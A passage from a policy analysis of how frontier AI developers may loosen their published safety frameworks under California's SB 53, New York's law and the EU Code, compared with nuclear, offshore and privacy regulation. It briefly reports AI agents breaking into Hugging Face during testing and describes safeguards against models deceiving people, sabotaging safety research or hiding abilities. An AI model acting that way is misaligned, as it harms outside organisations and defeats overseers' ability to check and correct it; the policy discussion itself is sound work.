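The state's new AI office may adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. If it required them to send amendments before a release, it could close most of the 30-day gap. But the act doesn't clearly let the office reject an amendment.

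The version that the governor signed in December included a rule that developers could not avoid by amending their safety frameworks. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model committing serious crimes on its own. Its penalties were ten times as high, and the state's attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

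Larkfield's board meeting would have achieved little under that rule. A court would have asked whether releasing the model without S created an unreasonable risk, regardless of what Larkfield's framework permitted at the time. The deleted requirement might even have become evidence against Larkfield, because it showed that the company had considered S necessary.

Under the old rule, a developer can't rewrite the standard when it has a model waiting for release. There are fair objections to the rule, though. Developers can't easily know in advance what a judge will consider unreasonable, and a judge who looks to common practice may accept poor safeguards if the whole industry has them. If courts treat old frameworks as evidence, companies also have a reason to write weaker ones from the start.

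New York also dropped a useful duty to keep records. The earlier text required developers to keep unredacted copies of their safety protocols, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. It also required them to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. An investigator could have used these records to check whether a revised protocol allowed a model that the previous one would have blocked. The new version only requires developers to keep, for five years, the material they redact from published documents.

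### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with weapons or loss of control. A company can show that it complies by signing the voluntary Code of Practice and following its safety and security chapter. A company that leaves the Code must still comply with the Act.

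Signatories must implement their frameworks and keep them up to date with the state of the art. They may change their frameworks, but must explain how and why in a changelog. They must also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, access to an update within five business days of confirming it. This deadline is shorter than California's, but Larkfield could still release its model on day 1 and inform the AI Office on day 5.

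The more important difference is that, under Measure 4.2 of the chapter, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must first take measures to make them acceptable, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. Larkfield could delete its requirement for S, but it would still have to justify releasing the model without S.

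Larkfield would decide that itself, using criteria from its own framework, so it could try to amend the criteria too. If it did, the Commission could disagree. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a company to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

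OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet the Code. Under the framework, when OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents why and lists foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding. This gives the company less room to invent a standard later. If OpenAI finds that it hasn't adhered to the Code, it will draft and carry out a plan to correct this, and update the framework "as appropriate". That update could tighten the rules or loosen the one OpenAI had failed to follow, as when Anthropic loosened its three-month testing deadline after missing it.

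| | California's SB 53 | New York, amended text | New York, earlier text | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the Code |
| May it loosen the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the protections still appropriately reduce the risk | Yes, if the framework stays state of the art |
| What must it disclose? | New text and justification within 30 days | The same | New text, with no stated deadline or duty to give reasons | Update to the AI Office within five business days, with reasons |
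| Is there a minimum? | Ten subjects, but no level of safety | The same | No release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $10 million, then $30 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

SB 315 in Illinois provides for annual audits from 2028. How much an audit restrains amendments depends on what the auditor checks the company against. If the auditor uses the company's current framework, Larkfield can prepare for the audit by deleting S, and the auditor will correctly report full compliance. An audit would be much more useful if the auditor compared the framework with the previous year's version and asked for the evidence behind each change that loosened it.

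### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect, and it concerned a reinterpretation. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity at launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safeguards.

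The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework and the law. Nolan (2026) reported both sides' arguments in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group said that a High cybersecurity rating requires safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before deployment.

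OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and internal experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

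OpenAI's reading makes some sense as a safety rule, because a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to do damage. But OpenAI published it in the report on the very model it exempted. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the criteria were unambiguous and criticised OpenAI for neither following its plan nor updating it before the release. If the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have clarified it before it had a model whose exemption depended on it.

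SB 53 is hard to apply to a case like this. If OpenAI only explained what its framework had always meant, it broke no rule and owed no justification. If it changed the framework, it had 30 days to publish the change and give reasons. It would have violated the framework only if a court found that the old text clearly required the safeguards. A vague framework therefore protects the company that wrote it, even without an amendment. Courts could reduce this protection by borrowing a rule from contract law, where judges often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it.

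Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company must adopt a safety plan of its choice and communicate honestly about it, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying ...". His group has since argued in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model.

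No public ruling had settled the complaint by December 2026. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards that, according to the article, apply to large-scale internal use. In an oversight letter about the break-in, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, asked how and when OpenAI had classified the models involved, and who had made the decision. It also asked what safeguards the classification required and whether they were in place before the test. A regulator would need the same information to identify a disguised violation.

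### Two documents

The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow, and OpenAI's reported defence was about how to interpret it. A similar complaint would be harder to make today. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, a public document focused on "specific regulatory obligations". It states that it is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, and it also serves as the public summary of the company's framework under the EU Code. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

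Anthropic has a similar arrangement. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it calls the policy its "voluntary framework" and says in a footnote that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". Both companies therefore make their best-known promises in documents that they don't treat as their frameworks under California law.

There are defensible reasons for this. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, while Anthropic's policy is about existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. A document that has to satisfy several legislatures is also a poor place to try out new ideas. And if any ambitious sentence could lead to a penalty, company lawyers would delete it.

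But the arrangement weakens enforcement. Suppose Larkfield keeps its rule about S in a well-known safety policy and writes in a separate compliance framework that it applies "appropriate" safeguards. It then releases the model without S and amends neither document, so it doesn't need the board meeting. It has openly violated its safety policy, but when the Attorney General asks whether it followed its compliance framework, it can answer that its existing filter was appropriate.

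OpenAI's actual documents differ in a similar way. The Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for cybersecurity and for loss of control, but it doesn't say that a model at a given cybersecurity tier needs safeguards against misalignment, and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. Breaking its rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk would breach SB 53. To prove such a breach, however, someone would have to show that OpenAI had misjudged what was acceptable, which is much harder than showing that a specific safeguard was missing.

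The Attorney General could reply that SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which both the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's policy seem to fit. The Attorney General could also argue that a company can't escape its legal duties by writing a second document, and a court might agree. OpenAI's wording gives this argument some support, because the Frontier Governance Framework states that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment. The company could answer that the law requires one framework and that it has clearly named the one it means.

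SB 53 prohibits developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, whether or not those statements appear in a legally required document. Anthropic could therefore face a penalty if it told the public that it was following its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy when it wasn't. However, a company that amends its voluntary policy and says so has told the truth.

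SB 53's duty to justify amendments also applies only to the framework a company publishes to comply with the law. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, the longest delay the law permits. If the companies are right about which document counts, OpenAI could rewrite its Preparedness Framework without having to justify the changes under SB 53. Anthropic would also have had no duty under SB 53 to justify withdrawing its pause commitment, the best-known amendment of 2026, though it did explain that change.

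thezvi cites Anthropic's compliance framework as proof that a developer will make one submission for the law and another "for real". He draws a lesson for future laws as well, which is that a company could meet a legal requirement for risk assessments with a document written for that purpose. His suspicion may be too strong as a description of Anthropic's motives, since Anthropic openly discloses the separation. It is a fair warning about what other companies could do.

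### Lawsuits under older laws

California's first major lawsuit over the safety of a frontier developer's testing relies on much older legal ideas. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its safety promises were deceptive. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

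Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which could cost the company far more than SB 53's penalty. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since July.

If OpenAI had openly withdrawn a promise before the test, it would be harder to show that the promise deceived anyone about the test. The amendment wouldn't weaken the nuisance claim in the same way, because that claim concerns the danger OpenAI created, which is the same whatever its framework permitted. SB 53 provides that its duties don't relieve a company of duties under other laws, so a developer that amends its framework just before a dangerous release may comply with SB 53 and still lose a nuisance case.

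Nuisance law is poorly suited to this purpose. Developers can't look up in advance which safeguards it requires, and Bonta didn't sue until four months after the attack. The investigation before the lawsuit may matter just as much for amendments. In late September, the state demanded answers about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A state could use a similar demand for board papers and test results to find out why a company had changed a rule.

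Securities law also applies to Anthropic now that its shares trade on the stock market. A listed company may not mislead investors about facts that matter to them. If Anthropic quietly changed how it measured a threshold and then told investors that its models hadn't reached it, shareholders who lost money could sue. The amended filing that Zinner reported shows that investors may now read Anthropic's judgment about a threshold in a legally regulated document.

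Still, securities law protects investors, not people who might die in a catastrophe. American courts have often treated general statements of corporate values as too vague to support a fraud claim. A company that tells investors it is loosening a safeguard to increase sales hasn't misled them, and some may support the change.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Amodei writes that Anthropic committed to this arrangement in the autumn and has since begun working with such evaluators. Groups like METR, which has already examined unpublished Anthropic data, are the natural choice for this work.

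Evaluators inside a company could supply the evidence that the public record lacks. An evaluator at Anthropic in May 2025 might have known whether the company's defences met the ASL-3 security standard before it loosened that standard, and could have seen whether anyone discussed the release when proposing the change. An evaluator who sees test cut-offs before and after a model runs could also spot gradual reinterpretation that a reader of published frameworks would miss.

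Evaluators' agreements with the company determine what they can do with this knowledge. thezvi praises the commitment to give evaluators employee-like access, which OpenAI has also made, but reports that neither company has fully kept it, partly because each has intellectual property to protect. Even with full access, an evaluator who isn't allowed to publish can't warn anyone outside the company. Because the commitment is voluntary, a company can also narrow the access, just as it can amend its framework.

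The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too. Executives from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles under which the companies voluntarily hold themselves to "robust internal controls". Amodei notes that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Loosening its framework the next day might have embarrassed a company in front of the president, but the accord gave nobody the power to stop it.

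### Proposals for stronger laws

In August 2026, OpenAI proposed amending SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The monitoring would help developers notice a model trying to get past another organisation's security. If California adopted the proposal, a company couldn't remove the requirement by editing its framework.

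In November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and slower frontier development.

The five elements would restrain amendments to different degrees. A law that only required companies to assess their risks would, like SB 53, let them choose the standard. thezvi supports such a requirement and wants independent audits, but he asks who would decide whether an assessment was good enough. A speed limit would give developers less discretion. If Congress required companies to wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor, Anthropic could no longer choose 14 days. But if 60 days proved far too long or too short, Congress would have to pass another law to correct it, unless the original law let an agency adjust the number.

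Amodei would also keep existing liability for harm, so that a company couldn't defend itself in court just by showing it had complied with the new law. He wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Others want federal law to override state rules (preemption), and Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress preempted the state laws without imposing a similar duty, an American developer could again violate its published framework without breaking any law written for such frameworks, at least outside the EU.

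## How other regulated fields separate amendment from violation

Under SB 53, Larkfield could drop its requirement for S one day, release the model the next and explain the change a month later. American nuclear plant operators can't loosen their emergency plans that way, nor can British oil platform operators loosen their safety cases. Both write their own safety documents, as AI developers do, but an outside authority controls how they may weaken them.

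### Enforced self-regulation

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed this arrangement as a general way to control companies. The government would require each company to write rules for its own operations. A public agency would invite comments on the rules, then approve them or send them back if they were too lax. An inspection group inside the company would do most of the enforcement, and the agency would check that the group was independent and tough enough. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence. If management overruled the inspection group, the group's director would have to tell the agency, and failing to do so would be a crime.

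Braithwaite thought that general regulations tend to be either hugely complicated or too bland to enforce, because they have to fit every company. Companies commonly ignore voluntary rules when compliance is expensive. A rule for one company can be short and specific, and the agency can let the company change it quickly, because an exception for one company sets no precedent for the rest.

He also expected a company's own inspectors to do a better job than government inspectors. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, he found that three inspectors from headquarters came twice a year without warning and usually stayed for over a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance.

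He also claimed that a company would benefit from having one rulebook instead of two. He was thinking mainly of cost and confusion, but the point matters more for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have separate compliance documents. If an agency had to approve the rules that a company's engineers actually follow, the company couldn't break its best-known promise and then point to a vaguer document.

Parts of this approach existed in 1982. American coal mine operators wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, and a federal agency approved them. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company went to prison for 60 days for not following an approved plan. In another case, Chrysler departed from specifications in its approved application to sell cars. It argued that the cars still met federal emission limits, but a federal court upheld the penalties.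 By the same reasoning, an AI developer that left out an approved safeguard couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody had misused the model.

Braithwaite also described a weaker arrangement for oil spills. Companies had to write a prevention plan and get an engineer to certify it, but the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the plan only if a spill occurred. A company that departed from its plan faced a penalty of $5,000 a day. SB 53 is similar but doesn't require an engineer's certification, so it penalizes a developer for breaking rules that nobody outside the company has approved.

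Braithwaite conceded that companies would try to get self-serving provisions past officials, whose lawyers would spend less time on the text. He wrote that there could be "no satisfactory answer" to this, except that companies find ways around every system of control. He also thought nobody could fully guarantee the independence of the internal group. Some limits, he thought, should never be open to local bargaining. For coal dust, for example, he wanted one national maximum, and thought a mine that couldn't meet it should close.

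Ayres and Braithwaite included an expanded version of the proposal in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They placed it in the middle of a range of strategies, in which a regulator would begin by trusting companies to regulate themselves and move to stricter methods if they abused that trust. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public interest groups to have the same information as the regulator, so that companies couldn't win over the regulator in private.

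### Nuclear emergency plans

The company that holds an American nuclear plant's licence writes a plan for responding to a radiation emergency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it. Section 50.54(q) of the federal regulations governs later changes. According to an older NRC notice, a company may change the plan without approval only if the change does not make it less effective and the plan still meets the legal standards. The current rule has the same test in slightly different words. A plan becomes less effective if the company becomes less able to perform an emergency planning function, which the NRC defines as a capability or resource necessary to prepare for and respond to such an emergency.

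Suppose a plant wants to cut its night response team from six people to four. It must first analyse whether four people can do everything the plan requires in the time available. If they can, the plant may make the cut but must keep the analysis and report the change within 30 days. If they can't, it must apply to the NRC and keep six people on the night shift until the NRC agrees. The plant can expand the team to eight without waiting for approval.

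The rule might discourage a cautious manager from expanding the plant's team. The NRC's definition of an emergency plan includes every change the company has made since the original approval, even those that didn't need approval. If the plant goes from six people to eight and later wants to return to six, it has to show that this doesn't reduce the effectiveness of the eight-person plan.

Emergency action levels are the instrument readings and events that require a nuclear plant's operator to declare an emergency. They are the closest equivalent in these plans to an AI framework's capability thresholds. An operator needs approval to replace the whole set of levels, even if it thinks the new set is just as good. NRC's *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, an undated draft, would have let operators make other changes to their plans first and report them within 30 days, much as SB 53 does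 for AI developers, but it would not have changed the rule on replacing the levels.

### Changes to the plant and to the calculations

A second rule covers the plant itself. Before a plant opens, the company submits a safety analysis report, which describes the equipment and procedures and includes calculations of what would happen in various accidents. *Changes, tests, and experiments*, section 50.59 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the company depart from that report without a licence amendment unless the change meets any of eight conditions or requires changing the licence's technical specifications.

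Four of the conditions cover changes that would more than minimally increase how often accidents happen, how likely important equipment is to malfunction, or how bad the results of either would be. Another covers new types of accident, and another covers malfunctions with new results. A seventh protects the design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material.

The last condition is the most useful for AI. A company needs approval to depart from the method it used to show that the plant was safe. Without that approval, it can switch only to a method the NRC has already approved for the purpose, and it can change part of the existing method only if the results are more cautious or essentially the same. Under a rule like section 50.59, Larkfield's testers would have needed approval each time they raised their cut-off for "serious help", because each increase made the same score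 look safer.

For each change the company makes without NRC approval, it must write an evaluation explaining why approval is not needed. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. An inspector can therefore check years later what the company knew when it made a change.

One problem with the rule is deciding what "minimal" means. In 1999, NRC staff proposed treating an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory guideline, though a separate guideline could set a tighter limit. Advisers to the NRC objected that nobody had properly justified the 10% figure and asked how the agency would manage incremental changes.

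A series of minimal changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the calculated radiation dose from an accident is 50 units and the guideline is 100. One change can use up 10% of the gap between them, which raises the dose to 55. The next can use up 10% of the remaining 45, which raises it to 59.5. After seven such changes, the gap has shrunk to 50 × 0.9⁷, or about 24 units, and the dose has risen by more than half, to about 76. Earlier, five AI developers produced a similar result by loosening their safeguards one after another, but here a single company can do it alone. The dose still can't exceed the guideline of 100.

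### Departures in an emergency

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once allowed no departures from licence conditions. It later added an exception for emergencies. A plant may now take reasonable action that departs from its licence if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure, and the plant must notify the NRC within an hour.

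The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* describes a 2004 industry template that required the highest-ranking company official to get a licensed senior operator's approval for such a departure. Some people in the industry asked whether this contradicted the agency's earlier position that, in an emergency, the decision passed up to more senior staff if they were available. The template seems the better model for AI companies because it gives the decision to someone who could lose a licence, rather than to the most senior executive present.

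The emergency exception doesn't change the rule. When the emergency ends, the plant has to comply with its licence again, and the company can't use the departure to establish a looser rule.

### Offshore safety cases

Britain adopted its present approach to offshore oil and gas after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator of an installation writes a safety case, a documented argument that it has identified and controlled the major hazards. A public authority has to accept the safety case, and the operator must then follow the procedures described in it.

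Under the UK Government's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), revisions that materially change the safety case "are not effective unless" the operator has sent the authority a version that clearly shows them. The authority must also accept the revisions before they take effect, according to Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*.

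Because a revision is "not effective" until the authority accepts it, an operator's board cannot change the safety case just by voting for a looser procedure. This is an example of what Hart called a disability. If the platform's crew starts using the looser procedure before the authority accepts it, the operator has broken the current safety case. The regulations define "current safety case", so a prosecutor can establish which version applied on a given day.

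AI developers often call their frameworks "living documents". *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, from the British oil industry's trade body, OEUK, quotes official guidance that safety cases are also meant to be "living" documents, which operators revise as necessary. So a document can be "living" even if its author can't change it alone.

Deciding what counts as material has caused trouble here too. *Material change to a safety case* (2011) describes a material change as one likely to alter the basis on which the authority accepted the original case. Britain's Health and Safety Executive issued this guidance under the previous regulations, from 2005, because some operators were still having difficulty with the question. Unlike the American emergency-plan rule, this test doesn't depend on whether the change loosens or tightens the rules, so an operator may need acceptance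 even for a major improvement. That makes some sense on an oil platform, where a new safety system can introduce new hazards. The test would suit AI less well, because a developer that discovers a new attack on its filters may need to tighten them within hours.

Under the 2005 regulations, an operator that departed from its safety case had a defence if it could prove that following the procedures wasn't in the best interests of people's health and safety, and that it had no time to revise them. Commercial pressure, such as a customer's threat to leave, would not have met the first condition.

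### Privacy policies

American companies can usually change their privacy policies without anyone's approval. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2004 it brought a case against a company that had retroactively loosened its policy.

Gateway Learning sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Its privacy policy promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, including details about customers' children. In June it revised its policy to allow this, and it kept renting information it had collected under the old promise.

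The commission treated the rentals before June as deceptive because they broke a promise. It also alleged that applying the new policy to the old information was unfair in itself, so Gateway could not have avoided the unfairness charge by revising its policy in March, before it rented anything. Gateway settled, so no court decided whether the commission was right. The settlement barred Gateway from applying material policy changes to customer information it already held unless those customers agreed, and made it give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

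Gateway remained free to apply a looser policy to new customers. The commission separated old from new roughly as Halliburton's savings clause separated existing disputes from future ones. The parallel with AI is weaker in one respect, because Gateway could write to each customer and ask for consent, while nobody can ask everyone a model might endanger. For AI, the sensible equivalent of old information is a model already in training or under assessment when the company changed the rule.

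### What the same rules would do in AI

The table applies six features of these systems to two cases. In the first, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. In the second, Brackwater releases a poorly protected model and Larkfield wants to drop S in response. The 30-day notice period is an assumption.

| Feature | Where it exists | ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Loosening after a competitor's release |
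|---|---|---|---|
| Outside approval for loosening but not for tightening | Nuclear emergency plans | The standard covers insiders until an authority agrees to exclude them | Larkfield needs S until an authority has checked Brackwater's safeguards |
| Advance notice | Offshore safety cases | The new standard starts on 13 June, 22 days after the release | The authority has 30 days to deal with Brackwater first |
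| No effect on products already under assessment | Privacy policies | Claude Opus 4 has to meet the old standard | The waiting model needs S, though later ones may not |
| Penalties tied to the version in force | Coal mines, offshore safety cases | Anthropic pays if its security on 22 May falls short of the old standard | Larkfield pays if it ships without S before the change takes effect |
| A narrow emergency exception that the company must report | Nuclear licences | Doesn't apply | Applies only if the release itself is urgently needed to protect people |
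| A legal minimum | Nuclear emergency plans | No approval can take security below the minimum | Brackwater has to meet the minimum too |

In the first case, Anthropic would have had to make its argument to someone who could ask for the evidence missing from its change log, such as how many employees had access to the model's weights. It might well have persuaded them. If its security already met the old standard, it could have released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May without asking anyone.

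The result also depends on which nuclear rule a legislature copied. Under the emergency-plan rule, excluding a class of attackers looks like a clear reduction in effectiveness. Under section 50.59, Anthropic could have argued that few employees were able to steal the weights, so the increase in risk was no more than minimal, and made the change on its own authority. It would still have had to write down its reasoning and keep it for inspectors, which is better than the present record but wouldn't have stopped the change.

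In the second case, Larkfield's position would be much weaker than under an escape clause. The emergency-plan rule compares a plant's new plan with its own old one, so a plant can't shrink its response team just because a plant down the river has a smaller team. But if Larkfield had an approved framework with a competitor clause, using the clause would count as compliance, so the authority would also need to approve Larkfield's finding that the clause's conditions had been met.

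An authority could do this better than Larkfield because it could demand Brackwater's confidential test results. It could also keep a running total of risk across companies, which a cumulative limit requires.

The legal minimum would do the most good in this case. If the law required both companies to have a filter that stops 90% of misuse attempts, Brackwater could not lawfully have released its model, and Larkfield would have had nothing to respond to.

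OpenAI's tightening of its security in August 2026 would have gone ahead as fast as it did, since it would have needed no approval.

### Slow or lenient regulators

Outside approval can take years. Braithwaite cites a finding that in 1973 the American nuclear regulator took an average of 6 months to approve a construction permit when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an opponent had full standing. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that more recent contested hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) often took years. Under the NRC's new schedule, hearings on licence amendments will generally have to finish within 12 months, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). An AI developer that finishes a model every 60 days would finish six models in those 12 months.

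Approval doesn't have to be slow. Coal-mine officials told Braithwaite that they could handle most mining plans in a couple of person-days, and that unusual ones might take up to 30 person-days. British offshore operators pay for the authority's advice on revisions, according to the UK Government's fee table, and AI developers could easily afford to do the same.

Requiring approval only for loosening would reduce the workload less than expected, since most of the changes Zhu counted weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. A better answer to the concern about delay is that the old rule stays in force while the authority deliberates, so the developer can still release its model by meeting that rule. A slow decision does harm when the old rule is mistaken, and the emergency exception would cover only the worst of those cases.

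A more serious worry is that the regulator will relax the rules itself. US nuclear regulation is a current example. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months, according to the NRC's website. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a package that its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would remove "unnecessary conservatism".

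The package includes changes to section 50.59. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, companies could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also change some evaluation methods without the NRC review now required, provided they had adopted an acceptable programme for checking such methods. This would loosen the condition that best guards against reinterpretation. The change may be reasonable, since modern methods can be more accurate than the ones they replace, but it would leave more of the judgment to the companies.

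The NRC has also reduced one of its internal checks. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a November rule that limits the work of the agency's independent safety advisers. The rule drops the language allowing the agency to refer licence amendments to them, although the agency can still request a particular review. The NRC also has fewer experienced staff. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, one of its commissioners says the people it has lost are "the very senior, most experienced folks".

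Outside approval therefore moves the power to amend to the regulator but doesn't remove it. This still helps, because the NRC doesn't profit from a looser rule, and it has to publish its proposal and take comments for 45 days. A plant planning a change that section 50.59 makes difficult can lobby to loosen the section, but its board can't loosen it on its own.

A legal minimum gives some protection against a lenient regulator, especially if the legislature writes it into a statute and states it as a number. In the same month, the NRC proposed to delete the open-ended requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", but the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that the numerical dose limits would stay. Nieh denied that the agency was lowering its safety standards.

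Public notice also helps, because it lets people outside the regulator object. Mine officials told Braithwaite that local miners had protested roof plans and forced the agency to reverse its approval. Employees of AI companies are in a similar position, since they often know which safeguards work and are affected by the results.

### Weak rules from the start

If Larkfield knows that it will need permission to drop S, it may never promise S. It could instead promise "appropriate filters", which it would never need to loosen. Requiring approval for amendments would then leave the public worse off, with control over a vague rule instead of a clear rule. The same problem arises in the privacy cases, since a company that reserves the right to share everything from the first day has no promise to retract.

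Only a legal minimum and approval of the original framework can answer this objection. Under Braithwaite's model, the agency sends back rules that are too lax, and a company that fails to write required rules can face a heavier penalty than one that breaks them. But officials have to know what a good rule looks like. Mining regulations in 1982 set separate standards for several ways of supporting a roof, and a company with its own design had to show that the design would protect miners at least as well. No regulator has a comparable list for AI safeguards, so the first legal minimum would probably be crude.

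Developers also need a reason to try stricter rules. If every improvement becomes the new baseline, as it does for nuclear emergency plans, a developer takes a risk whenever it tightens a rule. The authority could let developers try a stricter rule for one year and return to the level it had already approved if the trial went badly. They would have to announce the trial at the start, so that nobody mistook it for a lasting promise.

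Making amendments harder can also lead companies to openly violate their frameworks instead of amending them. Braithwaite cites the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who argue that tightening a standard makes compliance more expensive while the expected cost of breaking it stays about the same. Beyond some point, they argue, more companies choose to break it. SB 53's penalty is tiny compared with the sales Larkfield would lose by waiting for S. If California made amendments harder without raising that penalty, Larkfield might release the model and pay the fine. A fine based on turnover, as in the EU, would be a better deterrent.

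### Competitors abroad

A national authority can't supervise a developer in another country, but it can set conditions for selling in its own. Before an airline flies a new route, for example, the national aviation authority concerned has to approve its flight path, survival equipment and other procedures, according to Braithwaite. A legal minimum for AI could likewise cover every model on sale in a country, wherever the developer is based, as the EU's rules do.

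This doesn't help if a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can download them without the developer selling anything in the country. It also doesn't stop a foreign company from using a dangerous model in its own country. None of the six features solves either problem, and domestic developers could fairly complain that they were following rules their strongest rivals could ignore.

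An emergency exception could cover an extreme case if someone other than the developer declares the emergency. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a nuclear plant depart from its licence in a national security emergency, but an act of Congress or a government order must establish the emergency. Under the rogue-state exception in its first policy, Anthropic would only have consulted governments, whereas the nuclear approach would leave the decision to the government. A government that saw AI as a race might declare an emergency too readily, so the exception should expire unless the government renews it.

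In less extreme cases, a developer could present the facts about a foreign model in an ordinary application to the authority. The authority could reasonably approve a weaker filter if anyone can already download an equally helpful model that has no filter. It should reject the same argument for AI systems that do their developer's research, because the risk from each company's systems adds to the total risk.
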